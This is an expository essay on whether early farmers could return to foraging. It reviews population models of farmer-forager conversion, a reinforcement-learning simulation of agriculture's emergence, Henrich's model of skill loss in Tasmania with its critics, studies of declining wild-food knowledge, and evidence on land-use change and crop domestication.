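Weisdorf's community has no neighbours. In 1996, Aoki, Shida and Shigesada published equations for what happens when farmers spread into country where foragers already live. They divided people into the original farmers (F), foragers who had converted to farming (C) and remaining foragers (H, for hunter-gatherers). Xiao and Mori (2024), in *The long-time behavior of solutions of a three-component reaction-diffusion model*, restate the equations. Without the terms for movement across the landscape, they are:

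dF/dt = r_f F(1 − (F + C)/K_f)

dC/dt = r_c C(1 − (F + C)/K_f) + e(F + C)H

dH/dt = r_h H(1 − H/K_h) − e(F + C)H

As in the logistic equation, each r is a growth rate, and K_f and K_h are the carrying capacities for farmers and foragers, here given as densities. The conversion rate, e, measures how readily foragers take up farming when they meet farmers. The last term in the third equation subtracts converts from the foragers, and the same term in the second equation adds them to the farmers.

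Now suppose that a few families leave their village to live by foraging, in country where farmers have filled the land. The total density of farmers, F + C, equals K_f. The foragers are few, so H/K_h is close to zero and they are not yet short of wild food. The third equation becomes

dH/dt ≈ (r_h − eK_f)H

The foraging group grows only if its natural growth rate, r_h, is greater than eK_f, the conversion rate multiplied by the density of farmers. Suppose the group would grow by 1 per cent a year if left alone, but 2 per cent of its members join farming villages each year. It then shrinks by 1 per cent a year and halves in about 70 years. This can happen without anyone starving or dying early, because most of the foragers' grandchildren become farmers.

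The condition depends partly on the density of farmers, so the same families might succeed in one place and fail in another. Around central Europe's first farming villages, population density may have been about 14 times as high as across the wider region. At the lower density, a foraging group could withstand a conversion rate 14 times as high. So a group that moved well away from the villages would have had a much better chance than one that stayed in the nearest woods.

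Xiao and Mori proved that the same dividing line between foragers disappearing and persisting holds when the two populations move around at different speeds. The equations describe the spread of farming less well. They predict an advance of more than 2.8 km a year, but the average in Europe was about 1 km (Xiao 2018, *On a three-component degenerate reaction-diffusion model*).

### Losing land as well as members

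The 1996 equations have an odd feature. Farmers can fill the land without leaving the foragers any less of it, so conversion is the only thing that holds foragers back. Aoki (2020), in *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic*, corrected this by adding competition between the groups. A new coefficient, q, measures how much a full population of farmers reduces the foragers' living, on a scale where 1 means as much as a full population of foragers would. The condition for a small group to grow becomes

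r_h(1 − q) > eK_f

If q is 0.6 and the natural growth rate is 1 per cent, the group can lose at most 0.4 per cent of its members to farming each year without shrinking. If q is 1 or more, it shrinks even if nobody leaves.

Evidence from Europe suggests that few foragers took up farming. Aoki cites ancient DNA showing that early farmers in northern and southern Spain had more than 95 per cent of their ancestry from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, where Europe's first farmers came from. In central Europe, separate foraging and farming groups lived near each other for a long time. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, which combines archaeological and genetic evidence, also finds that farming spread mainly because farmers moved in and replaced foragers, and that farmers very rarely passed on their practices to foragers.

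The main evidence for a high conversion rate is an estimate, based on records of Christian missionaries, that each farmer converted between 2.3 and 4.7 foragers per generation. Aoki points out that these records seem to include only successful encounters. Missionaries were also trying to convert people, and Neolithic farmers may not have been.

If conversion was as rare as the DNA suggests, the 1996 equations predict that most foragers would survive alongside farmers indefinitely. Foragers eventually disappeared from most of Europe, which suggests that losing land and game mattered more than losing members to farming. But families who had recently left a village, unlike foragers who had never farmed, would speak the farmers' language, have relatives among them and know how to grow crops, so they could rejoin easily. Their conversion rate was probably much higher than the rate estimated from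 ancient DNA.

None of these equations includes people moving from farming to foraging, so they can describe what happens to a group after it leaves farming, but not how often groups would leave. Suppose one in 10,000 farmers leaves to forage each year, while conversion to farming reduces the number of foragers by 1 per cent a year. Arrivals would balance losses once there was about one forager for every hundred farmers, so the district would always have some foragers even though no foraging group lasted. An archaeologist who found their camps might conclude that these people had never farmed.

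### Iberia, Denmark and Kyushu

*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) fits equations of this kind to archaeological evidence from eastern Iberia, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu, each an area of roughly 50,000 square kilometres. Its equation for foragers has almost the same form as the one above, with a single term for everyone the foragers lose through contact with farmers. That term covers violence, disease, emigration and conversion, so foragers who "disappear" in the model have not necessarily died.

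The team ran the equations many times with different growth rates and losses. For each run they generated the radiocarbon dates that such a history would have left, and they kept the runs whose dates best matched the real ones. The table gives the average result, followed in brackets by the range that contains 95 per cent of the estimates.

| Region | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared | Share of runs in which they disappeared during the period studied |
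|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 (137–213) | 341 (262–424) | 98% |
| Kyushu | 417 (315–513) | 523 (389–651) | 100% |
| Denmark | 458 (387–527) | 735 (669–795) | 45% |

Foragers were still present at the end of more than half the runs for Denmark, so 735 years probably understates how long they lasted. If they could persist that long with farmers nearby, a group that gave up farming could also have lived as foragers for many generations, at least where farmers were slow to fill the land.

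The study is much weaker evidence that farmers were bound to replace foragers. To save computing time, Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues fitted only versions of the model in which farmers survive in the long run. They also left out switching from farming to foraging, reasoning that reversions were temporary within an average trend towards farming. The results therefore show how long the replacement took, given that it happened. They rest on only 69 radiocarbon dates for Iberia, 58 for Kyushu and 102 for Denmark, and many of the estimated rates have wide ranges.

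In Iberia and Denmark, the farming population grew faster than early farmers normally did through births alone, so migrants probably made up part of the increase. This fills a gap in Weisdorf's model, in which a community that shrank and went back to foraging would stay small unless its own members chose to have more children. Where farmers were still arriving, newcomers could fill the empty land whatever the foragers chose.

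When the team explored the equations without fitting them to any region, they found four possible outcomes. Farmers alone might survive, or foragers alone, or both together. In the fourth case, where each group does the other a lot of harm, only one survives, and which one depends on how many of each there were at the start. This is a genuine lock-in, because land that has filled with farmers stays with farmers even though foragers could have held it if they had been there in large enough numbers. Under those conditions, a few families could not return to foraging, but a large enough group might.

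### Farmers who kept cultivating when wild food recovered

In *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) placed a few agents, computer programs that each control one simulated individual, in a landscape of 900 squares. The agents learned by trial and error what brought the most reward, and no rule required them to farm.

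Three kinds of plant grew there. A wild plant sprang up at random and gave a small reward to any agent that ate it. A second plant gave a larger reward, especially if watered, but a useless weed usually crowded it out. The agents could move, carry seeds and water, harvest plants and protect a patch of ground. Each run lasted 25 cycles of summer and winter, and the agents trained over a million runs.

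When wild plants were scarce, the agents learned to cultivate. They cleared weeds in summer, spread seeds and water in winter, and moved about less. They learned this only if Hamon and colleagues had set them to value later rewards almost as much as immediate ones, because cultivation takes effort long before it brings any reward. When wild plants were abundant, the agents kept foraging and never discovered cultivation, even though it could have brought them more reward.

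To test whether the agents would return to foraging, the team kept the number of agents at four while making abundant wild plants gradually scarce and then restoring them. The agents foraged at first, took up cultivation as the wild plants dwindled, and kept cultivating after the plants recovered. At the same level of wild food, they foraged before the shortage but cultivated after it, a pattern called hysteresis.

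Population growth cannot explain the lock-in, because the number of agents stayed at four and wild plants could always feed them all. In discussing their results, Hamon and colleagues attribute the lock-in to feedbacks among population size, the altered environment and the supply of food. But population size was fixed in the trial, and changes to the environment could contribute only within an episode, because the program reset the landscape at the end of each one, with new seeds in random places. Only what the agents had learned carried over to the next episode.

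The agents seem to have made a discovery rather than fallen into a trap. They would probably never have found their new way of living without the shortage, but it could yield more than foraging even when wild plants were common, so they had no reason to go back. Weisdorf's farmers, by contrast, work longer than their ancestors for the same surplus and would go hungry if they stopped. Only they would have been better off if their community had never started farming and had stayed small.

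The experiment shows that a temporary shortage can have permanent effects without any growth in population. If something similar happened in prehistory, people could have learned to cultivate during a dry century, and their descendants might have kept their gardens after the rains returned simply because the gardens were worth having. The experiment cannot show how strong the attachment to gardens was, because the wild plants recovered only to their earlier abundance.

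### A second threshold

Hamon and colleagues also wrote a simplified set of equations without learning, in which a return to foraging is possible. The equations track the share of people who farm, which rises when farming pays better than foraging and falls when it pays worse. As the wild plant's regrowth rate falls, this share changes little until the rate reaches a threshold, and then almost everyone switches to farming. Foraging comes back only if the rate then rises above a second, higher threshold.

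The gap between the two thresholds arises partly because farmers change what grows around them. They clear the weeds, so weeding gets easier. With the values the team chose, they also come across and remove wild plants 1.4 times as often as foragers do. At a regrowth rate of 1, wild plants cover half the land if everyone forages but only about 42 per cent if everyone farms. Wild plants would have to regrow 40 per cent faster to cover half the land when everyone farms. Until they do, anyone considering a return to foraging finds less wild food than the foragers used to have.

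The simplified equations reproduce the hysteresis, but perhaps for a different reason. The learning agents largely stopped eating wild plants once they cultivated, and they kept expanding their crop as wild plants returned. In the equations, farmers deplete wild plants faster than foragers do, and the crop slowly declines as wild plants return. Both versions support the general idea that farming can outlast the conditions that started it, but they leave open whether this happens because of what people know or because of what is left on the land.

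In the simulation, cultivation failed to take hold in groups of more than about five agents, because some ate the crops without doing any of the work, which left the others little reason to plant. Letting agents keep their positions between episodes raised the limit to about ten. Cultivation spread in larger groups only when Hamon and colleagues let successful agents multiply and pass on what they had learned. It then survived in groups of up to 32 agents, the most their computers could handle. The population did grow in this version, but Hamon and colleagues did not use it to test what happens when wild plants go from abundant to scarce and back to abundant. Real farmers also had property rules to deter people from eating what others had grown. Where those rules failed, a village might have lost its farming without anyone deciding to forage.

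The model leaves out food storage, which Hamon and colleagues list as a limitation. The agents in the lock-in trial also could not starve, since a bad season only reduced their reward. In a real village facing a lean season, a full granary gave people a strong reason to plant again. Adding storage would therefore probably make farming harder to leave, though a community that had learned to store grain might also have stored wild food and needed its fields less.

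## The loss of foraging skills

In the simulation by Hamon and colleagues, agents kept cultivating because of what they had learned. Real farmers might also have kept farming because they had lost the skills to forage. Even a community small enough to live on wild food has to know how to find it, catch it and make it safe to eat. After generations of relying on crops, its members might have lost some of that knowledge. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because something else now does the job. People have the same worry about heavy users of AI.

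### What a forager has to know

Hunters have to use prints, droppings and broken plants to work out which animal passed, how long ago and where it was heading. Gatherers need to know when each plant ripens, since many are worth gathering for only a few weeks, and which plants will feed people through the lean season. Some of the most nourishing plants are harmful until treated. Native Californians pounded acorns and rinsed out the bitter tannins. Aboriginal Australians soaked or aged cycad seeds, which can otherwise make people seriously ill, so it is dangerous to learn such methods by trial and error.

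Making equipment also takes knowledge. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how foragers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made a bone-tipped arrow. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and a small error in straightening the shaft or attaching the feathers could spoil the arrow.

Other knowledge goes out of date within days. Jang and Redhead (2025), in *Transmission networks of long-term and short-term knowledge in a foraging society*, surveyed all 132 inhabitants of a village of BaYaka, forest foragers in the Republic of the Congo who also grow some crops. Foraging skills passed mainly from older to younger people in small clusters that were probably families, and only 8 per cent of these links ran in both directions. News of where to find food, such as a fruiting tree, spread more widely, and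 45 per cent of those links ran both ways. A family that left its village to forage could take its skills along, but it would no longer hear from others where food was.

It would also need to know whose land it was on. In both Tasmania and Tierra del Fuego, according to Henrich, bands often controlled particular territories. Newcomers had to find out whom to ask for access, so they needed to know the right people as well as how to use a bow.

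No one person has all of a community's knowledge of wild foods. *The roles and values of wild foods in agricultural systems* cites a site in Nepal where women over 35 could describe the uses of 65 per cent of the edible wild species, while young men could describe only 23 per cent. A group of young men who left to forage there would have lacked most of their village's knowledge of plants.

### How long it takes to become good

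*The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) draws on the largest body of evidence on age and hunting skill, about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. It estimates how skill changes with age, after allowing for differences in working time and equipment. The average hunter's skill peaks at 33, but it is already at 89 per cent of its maximum at 18 and does not fall below that level until after 56. The average peak ranged from about 24 at two sites, one in Peru and one in Papua New Guinea, to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia. Some hunters had only half the skill of others in the same community.

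The figure for 18-year-olds is less certain than the peak. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* points out that only 7 per cent of the observations came from people under 20, and 0.2 per cent from children under 10. More than 60 per cent of the records came from one people, the Aché of Paraguay, although Koster and colleagues estimated a separate curve for each site.

*How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that forager children can make simple tools, gather plants and hunt small animals by the end of late childhood, but take until adulthood to master big-game hunting, ecological knowledge and tools with several parts. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, who both forage and garden, hunters' rate of kills did not peak until age 39. But *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* cites a study that found the Tsimane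 had acquired most of their skills by age 20. Both findings could be true if people become competent early and then improve slightly over many years.

These ages are all for people who grew up among hunters. An 18-year-old near peak skill may already have been practising for ten years. A farmer who started at 30 would have an adult's strength and might know the local animals well, but might have no experienced hunter to learn from. None of these studies measured how quickly such a beginner learns, so 15 or 20 years is a reasonable estimate for someone raised as a forager but a poor guide to how long a farmer would need to retrain.

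### How a community forgets

A community can lose a skill even if nobody forgets it, because the people who have it may die before teaching it to anyone. Suppose a village knows how to make a poisonous nut safe to eat, but does so only when the grain harvest fails. The youngest people who helped in the last bad year were 15, and good harvests follow. Thirty years later, anyone over 45 can still teach the others. After 50 years, the only teachers are over 65, few and out of practice. After 70 years, probably nobody alive has done it.

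In this sequence, people first stop practising the skills, then the teachers disappear, and finally children no longer learn them. *Is Hunting Still Healthy?*, a review of research on Indigenous hunting and fishing, reports much the same complaints from older people: school and paid work took up the time in which the young would have learned, equipment cost money, and young people saw less of their elders.

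Relying on a few remaining experts is also risky. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that when many people learn from one teacher, a population can behave as if it were much smaller than it is, which makes rarer ways of doing things more likely to disappear by chance.

### Henrich's threshold

Skills can also decline while people are still teaching them. In Henrich's model, each person has a level of skill, z, at some task such as making nets. N learners all try to copy the most skilled person, but imperfectly. The most likely result is a copy that falls short of the teacher by an amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount that depends on β, so an occasional learner outdoes the teacher through luck or a useful mistake. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

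Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The −α term is the loss in copying. The other terms come from the Gumbel distribution, the lopsided curve Henrich uses for the spread of learners' results. The best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean, so a larger group has a better teacher to copy. The mean is 0.577β above the most likely result because lucky learners pull it up.

Skill holds steady when the change is zero:

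0 = −α + β(0.577 + ln N*)

ln N* = α/β − 0.577

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

N* is the threshold number of learners. If α is seven times β, N* is e^6.423, or about 616. In units of β, a group of 1,000 learners would gain about 0.5 in skill each generation, and a group of 200 would lose about 1.1.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to maintain it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
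| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A shrinking population therefore loses its hardest skills and keeps the rest. A fall from 4,000 learners to 800 endangers only skills with a ratio between about 7.3 and 8.9.

N is the number of people learning a particular skill. A village of 1,000 in which 50 young people learn to track has an N of 50 for tracking. If all 500 men in a region once hunted and farming raised its population twentyfold, N for hunting would still be 500 if one man in 20 took it up. So the model doesn't imply that farmers had to lose foraging skills. They would lose them if the share of people learning fell faster than the population grew, or if the remaining hunters were too scattered to learn from one another.

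### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, where people foraged and never farmed. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, they recorded about 24 kinds of tool there, while people on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more. Henrich argues that the Tasmanians had lost, or had never developed, bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs.

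The archaeological evidence for loss is strongest for bone tools. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago. Fish seem to have once supplied about 21 per cent of the islanders' meat, but fish bones disappear from the record by 3,800 years ago. European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted at the idea of eating fish. Henrich acknowledges a rival reading, in which the early fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals and the islanders had never fished.

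Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and excludes children, one sex (since men and women did different work) and older people unlikely to learn anything new. That leaves 800 to 1,000 learners in a network that had once extended into southern Australia. Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer over the same period, which fits a model where easy skills can improve while hard ones decay.

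Other archaeologists have suggested that the islanders gave up whatever was no longer worth the effort in a cold maritime climate. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which lies about 10 degrees further south and has a similar climate. Foragers there fished, sewed skins into capes and hunted with bows, nets and barbed spears. Climate alone is therefore unlikely to explain everything the Tasmanians lacked, though there could still have been local reasons for dropping a particular tool.

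### Objections to the case and the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the history and the model. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one was easy: a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on something rough. After giving up bone points, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, which were all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also describe Tasmanian boats as seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes the same boats as crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull.

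Vaesen and colleagues object mainly to the model's assumptions about who learns from whom. They think parents are the main teachers in small societies, and simulations show no link between population size and skill when children learn only from a parent or copy whatever most people do. They add that people who notice a skill declining can practise more, and that a group whose nets catch 90 fish instead of 100 may well keep using them.

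Henrich had already considered learning from parents. If a share p of learners copy the best person and the others copy a parent, the equation becomes

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

If only a tenth of learners copy an expert (p = 0.1), skill changes a tenth as fast as if all of them did, but the threshold number of learners needed to keep it stays the same. In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue that p is rarely zero, because children tend to learn from their parents first and then switch to somebody better. This answer is good but incomplete, because the equation assumes that children who copy a parent lose no skill on average. If they lost as much as those who copy an expert, the gains from finding the best teacher would have to offset everybody's losses, and keeping a hard skill would take more learners than the threshold suggests.

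The evidence from real toolkits is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two supported an effect of population size and six did not, and four of those six found a link only with environmental risk. *Expanding the causal menu* likewise reports that, among hunter-gatherers, risk predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. Henrich and colleagues respond that a census is the wrong measure, because a small group in regular contact with its neighbours belongs to a large pool of learners. They also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept or built up more skill. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a reply to an earlier defence by Henrich, finds no fault in the mathematics but argues that applying it to foragers' tools relies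 on an invalid assumption.

So the model does show that a small group of learners can lose a hard skill they still value, given a certain way of learning. It is doubtful that this happened in Tasmania. Even on Henrich's account, the islanders continued to live as foragers, with fewer techniques, for more than 3,000 years after their bone tools and fish bones disappear from the record.

### Losses in living communities

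Until recently, the Awiakay of Papua New Guinea, a group of about 500 people, lived mainly by processing sago (a starch from palm trunks), hunting, fishing and gathering, with a little gardening. One way they fished was to drug the fish in a creek with *Derris* roots and spear them when they rose to the surface. A gold rush began on their land in 2020, and most families now spend long periods in gold camps and buy rice and tinned fish with the gold they find. For *Traditional ecological knowledge and local language amid a gold rush* (2026), Hoenigman and Si showed about 60 people 80 photographs of local plants and animals in late 2025 and asked for their Awiakay names. A girl of eight and a half, whose family had spent much of her life in the camps, could not name any. A boy of eight whose family seldom went there named 15.

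Children with little exposure to mining tended to score higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and younger children know fewer names anyway. Names are also an imperfect measure of practical knowledge. Everyone knew that the pitcher plant can serve as a drinking cup, but only adults could name it. Almost all the children could name the *Derris* plant, however. The study is best read as an early baseline, taken about five years into a change that could take a generation to show its full effect.

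In Ethiopia, *Ethnobotanical study of wild edible plants among Oromo communities in Aseko District* found that people over 50 named a median of five wild food plants, while people under 35 named two. A comparison at a single date can't show whether the younger group missed out on learning about the plants or has just had less time to learn.

Repeat surveys can separate these explanations. When researchers first visited parts of southern Yemen between 1988 and 1992, children and young adults knew about as much about wild edible plants as everyone else. *Wild edible plants traditionally collected and used in southern Yemen* reports that by 2014 to 2016, people over 60 still knew their plants well, but many young people mixed up the names or could not recall them. This is the pattern we would expect if adults kept what they had learned and the next generation never learned it.

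What people eat can change even faster. Between 2009 and 2021/22, the share of people in rural Tanzania who had eaten wild food in the previous week fell from 98 to 72 per cent in the wet season and from 93 to 61 per cent in the dry season. The number of kinds of wild food they ate fell from 92 to 49. But *Food environment change on wild food consumption in rural Tanzania* measured consumption, and people may remember plants they have stopped eating. The wild food they still ate came increasingly from farmland, and knowing the weeds of a maize field is of limited use to someone who moves into the forest.

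Communities lose knowledge unevenly. *Wild Food and Medicinal Plant Knowledge Amidst Biocultural and Linguistic Rarefaction* found that the Walser, a German-speaking people of the Italian Alps, have kept gathering a core of 14 groups of plants. One plant missing from the latest record is lady's mantle, which comes in dozens of nearly identical forms and is hard to identify without a teacher. Its absence fits Henrich's prediction about difficult skills but is weak evidence for it, because the older and newer records come from different valleys and people may never have used the plant much. *Wild edible plants of Bhutan* concludes that people pass on their knowledge less reliably where they have lost access to wild plants or stopped using them regularly.

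None of this is direct evidence about the first farmers, who had no schools, shops or gold camps. Places farmed for thousands of years may offer the most telling comparison. *Searching for a ghost?!* found very little knowledge of wild vegetables left on the islands of Gozo and Kasos and in part of Corsica. It attributes this to abandoned land, emigration, desertification and seasonal tourism. If so, the knowledge survived thousands of years of farming and disappeared when people stopped working the land.

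### Whether lost knowledge could block a return

Farmers elsewhere have also kept foraging. None of the 40 societies studied by Koster and colleagues lived by foraging alone, yet they produced skilled hunters. *A systematic review of foraging as lifestyle, livelihood, and landscape management strategy* (Sardeshpande and Mabhaudhi, 2025), which drew on 353 studies, describes farming households in Ghana, Kenya and Morocco that forage routinely, and others in Timor-Leste that treat wild food as a safety net. The skills most at risk were probably those that farming replaced completely, such as those needed for long hunting trips far from the fields and for processing wild staples that grain had made unnecessary.

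People could also relearn foraging skills they had lost. The Mlabri of Thailand, whose ancestors were probably farmers, came to live largely by foraging. So did the Polynesian settlers of southern New Zealand, where it was too cold for their crops.

The lost skills would matter most if people had to relearn them quickly. In the earlier example, a district had twice as many people as its wild food could feed, and a year's grain would cover the shortfall for two years if everyone foraged skillfully. If beginners brought in only half as much, wild food would meet a quarter of the district's needs instead of half, and the grain would run out after 16 months. In a sudden return to foraging, some people would therefore die who might have lived with better skills. But if the population shrank slowly over 69 years, as in the same example, children could grow up foraging while crops still made up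 the difference. Two generations could reach the age at which hunters peak, so relearning would add little to the delay.

A few families leaving a village would relearn foraging faster if foragers lived nearby and were willing to teach them. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* found, in simulations of central African hunter-gatherers, that groups could keep complex skills even at low population densities, as long as they picked up ideas from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them. Without such contact, a small group would probably have to use simpler techniques. These would bring in less food, so the same land would support fewer people.

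Lost knowledge could block a return to foraging by itself only where survival depended on one difficult technique that nobody within reach still knew. Plausible examples are making Arctic clothing and removing the poison from a staple food where there was little else to eat in winter. How often this happened depends on how easily people can reinvent such techniques. *Use it or lose it*, which models how Neanderthals might have lost the ability to light campfires from wildfires, assumes that one person could not work out even that whole procedure alone. The assumption is reasonable, but a community with several years and some stored grain would have had better odds. In most places, people would have had other wild foods to eat while they learned.

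## Changed land and domesticated species

Even people who still knew how to forage, or had relearned it, needed wild plants and animals nearby. The estimates of foraging capacity given so far apply to land that nobody had farmed. After centuries of clearing, ploughing and grazing, a territory could hold much less wild food than the first farmers' ancestors had found there. Farmers also came to rely on crops that die out unless people sow them, so abandoned fields would not feed anyone for long.

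### How farming used up wild food

When farmers cleared woodland, they lost acorns, hazelnuts and other tree foods, along with cover for deer and boar. Ploughing and hoeing killed plants that foragers dug up for their bulbs and roots, and destroyed stands of wild grasses, including the ancestors of the crops. Sheep, goats and cattle ate wild plants before they could set seed, and competed with gazelle and deer for pasture. Where roots no longer held the soil, rain and wind carried it away, and both crops and wild plants grew less well in the thinner soil.

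Villagers also hunted around the same place all year, while mobile bands could move on when game became scarce. Large animals are especially vulnerable to overhunting because they breed slowly. If a herd of 1,000 grows by 5 per cent a year, hunters can take 50 animals a year indefinitely, but taking 80 a year would wipe it out in about 20 years.

Farming did much less harm to foods that came from outside the farmed land. A coastal village could clear its whole valley and still have shellfish.

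### Ten thousand years of land use

The broadest dated evidence comes from *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (ArchaeoGLOBE Project, 2019), which collected 711 questionnaires from 255 archaeologists on how people used the land in 146 regions between 10,000 years ago and 1850. In 40 per cent of regions, people foraged on no more than a fifth of the land by 8,000 years ago. That share of regions rose to 63 per cent by 3,000 years ago and 73 per cent by 1850. The earliest figure is slightly inflated because about ten regions had no inhabitants at the start.

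Foraging began to decline in south-west Asia between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago, and in most other places around 4,000 years ago or later. *Early to Mid-Holocene land use transitions in South Asia* finds that foraging was still the main land use in South Asia 6,000 years ago. Continuous cultivation, which leaves little room for wild plants, covered more than 1 per cent of the land in only 12 ArchaeoGLOBE regions 6,000 years ago, but in 65 by 2,000 years ago.

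The ArchaeoGLOBE Project concludes that the replacement of foraging "appears largely irreversible over the long term", while noting local reversals in numerous regions. But the survey measured how much land people foraged on, which could shrink because people preferred their crops or because wild food had run out. It also relies on expert judgement, and archaeologists know far more about Europe and south-west Asia than about central Africa.

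Researchers disagree about when the damage became serious. According to *Legacy effects of selective coppicing on forest regeneration in Bronze Age Italy*, some blame only recent economic growth, while others trace irreversible changes back to the first farmers and herders. Beyer and Manica (2021), in *Range Sizes of the World’s Mammals, Birds, and Amphibians*, give the first view some support. They combined maps of past climate and land use with the habitat needs of 16,919 species. Until AD 300, the typical species had a range within 0.2 per cent of its potential size in 1850. By 1850 it had lost 3.6 per cent of that potential range, and the loss is now about 18 per cent.

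Foragers near farming villages could have lost much more than these figures suggest. Hunters can make an animal scarce without shrinking its range. A species could also vanish from one valley while losing very little of its total range, and families leaving a village there could not hunt in a forest 500 km away. Beyer and Manica also relied on a reconstruction of past land use that puts the start of intensive farming in 27 regions more than 1,000 years later than the archaeologists' answers do.

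Today's losses are larger. *Circling the drain* reports that the total mass of plants on land has fallen by about half since farming began, although much of that was inedible wood. *Functional saturation of Earth’s habitable domains* reports measurable human pressure on about 75 per cent of the land.

### How long wild mammals could feed people today

In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) estimated the combined weight of the world's mammals. They found population counts for 392 wild land species and used a statistical model to estimate the populations of 4,413 others. The counted species are 6 per cent of wild land mammal species but make up about 55 per cent of the estimated weight, because they include many of the largest.

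| Mammals | Total weight (million tonnes) | Weight per person alive today (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 | 79 |
| Humans | 390 | 49 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 | 5 |
| Wild mammals on land | 22 | 2.8 |

Wild mammals make up about 5 per cent of the world's mammal biomass, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), and most of that 5 per cent is in the sea.

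People at 49 tropical forest sites ate an average of 41.7 kg of wild meat each a year, according to *Wild meat consumption in tropical forests spares a significant carbon footprint*. If everyone alive ate at that rate, the world's wild land mammals would last 24 days, even if every part of them were edible. They would last less than a day as the only food. If half of each animal is edible and the meat supplies 1,500 kilocalories per kilogram, a reasonable value for lean game, they would provide about 2,060 kilocalories per person, less than the roughly 2,480 that recorded foragers used in a day. If wild land mammals instead weigh 38 million tonnes in total, Greenspoon and colleagues' highest plausible figure, they would last about a day and a half.

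After that, no animals would be left to breed. If hunters took a fifth of the animals each year, a rate many large species could not withstand, each person would get about four hours' worth of food a year.

Among 10 million people, a population that wild food might support, the same animals would come to 2,200 kg per person. A fifth of that is about ten times what a person at the forest sites ate in a year. So game is short today mainly because there are so many people, but it is also unevenly spread. Ten species account for about 40 per cent of the weight, and white-tailed deer in the Americas alone make up more than a tenth.

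The amount of game lost to farming is harder to estimate. Our World in Data puts the mass of wild land mammals at about 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago, which implies that three-quarters of it has gone since. *Circling the drain* puts the mass of vertebrates at 300 million tonnes about 11,000 years ago. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people have largely ignored how uncertain such figures are.

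Hunters had also depleted large animals long before anyone farmed. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses genetic evidence from 139 surviving species to estimate that the total weight of large animals fell by 92 to 95 per cent over the past 50,000 years. It finds that declines had become widespread by some time between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and attributes them more to the spread of humans than to the climate. Foragers lived without most of these animals for thousands of years. Estimates of foraging capacity based on recent foragers already reflect that loss, so the loss is not an additional reason why farmers could not return to foraging.

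### Crops that cannot sow themselves

Some wild wheat and barley plants carry a mutation that keeps the ripe ear from breaking apart and dropping its seeds. This is a serious handicap in the wild, because the seeds stay on the stalk for birds to eat or fall in a clump and crowd one another. But people who cut ripe ears and carry them home lose much of the grain from brittle ears and keep almost all of it from tough ones. If they sow part of that harvest, the next crop contains a larger share of plants with the mutation.

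Ahedo and colleagues report that this change took 2,000 to 4,000 years, which implies that plants with tough ears had an average advantage of only 0.3 to 0.7 per cent per harvest. It could have happened much faster. If one plant in 1,000 had tough ears, and each cycle of harvesting and sowing doubled the ratio of tough plants to brittle ones, tough plants would outnumber brittle ones after 10 harvests and make up 999 in 1,000 after 20. Early cultivators may have cut the ears before they were fully ripe, beaten the grain into baskets or gathered fresh seed from wild stands, all of which would weaken the selection. For many centuries, then, people who walked away from their plots would have left behind plants that could still sow themselves.

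By the end of the process, the plants needed people. People had come to need the plants too, though in a different way. Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Plant Coevolution*, describe this with two equations for carrying capacity:

K_H = b_H + u_P P

K_P = b_P + u_H H

H is the number of people and P is the number of plants. The first term in each equation is the number that could live without the other species. The second is the extra number the other species supports. u_P and u_H measure how much each plant and each person adds, respectively. Available space limits the number of plants. Both populations can also change over time towards types that do more for each other.

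The numbers in the table are invented. They illustrate a case in which domestication makes each plant more useful to people but unable to grow wild, and clearing land for the crop reduces people's other food.

| | Tended wild plant | Domesticated crop |
|---|---|---|
| People the land can support | 100 + 0.5P | 60 + 0.8P |
| Plants the land can support | 40 + H | H |
| People once both populations settle | 240 | 300 |
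| Plants once both populations settle | 280 | 300 |
| People supported without the plant | 100 | 60 |
| Plants supported without people | 40 | 0 |

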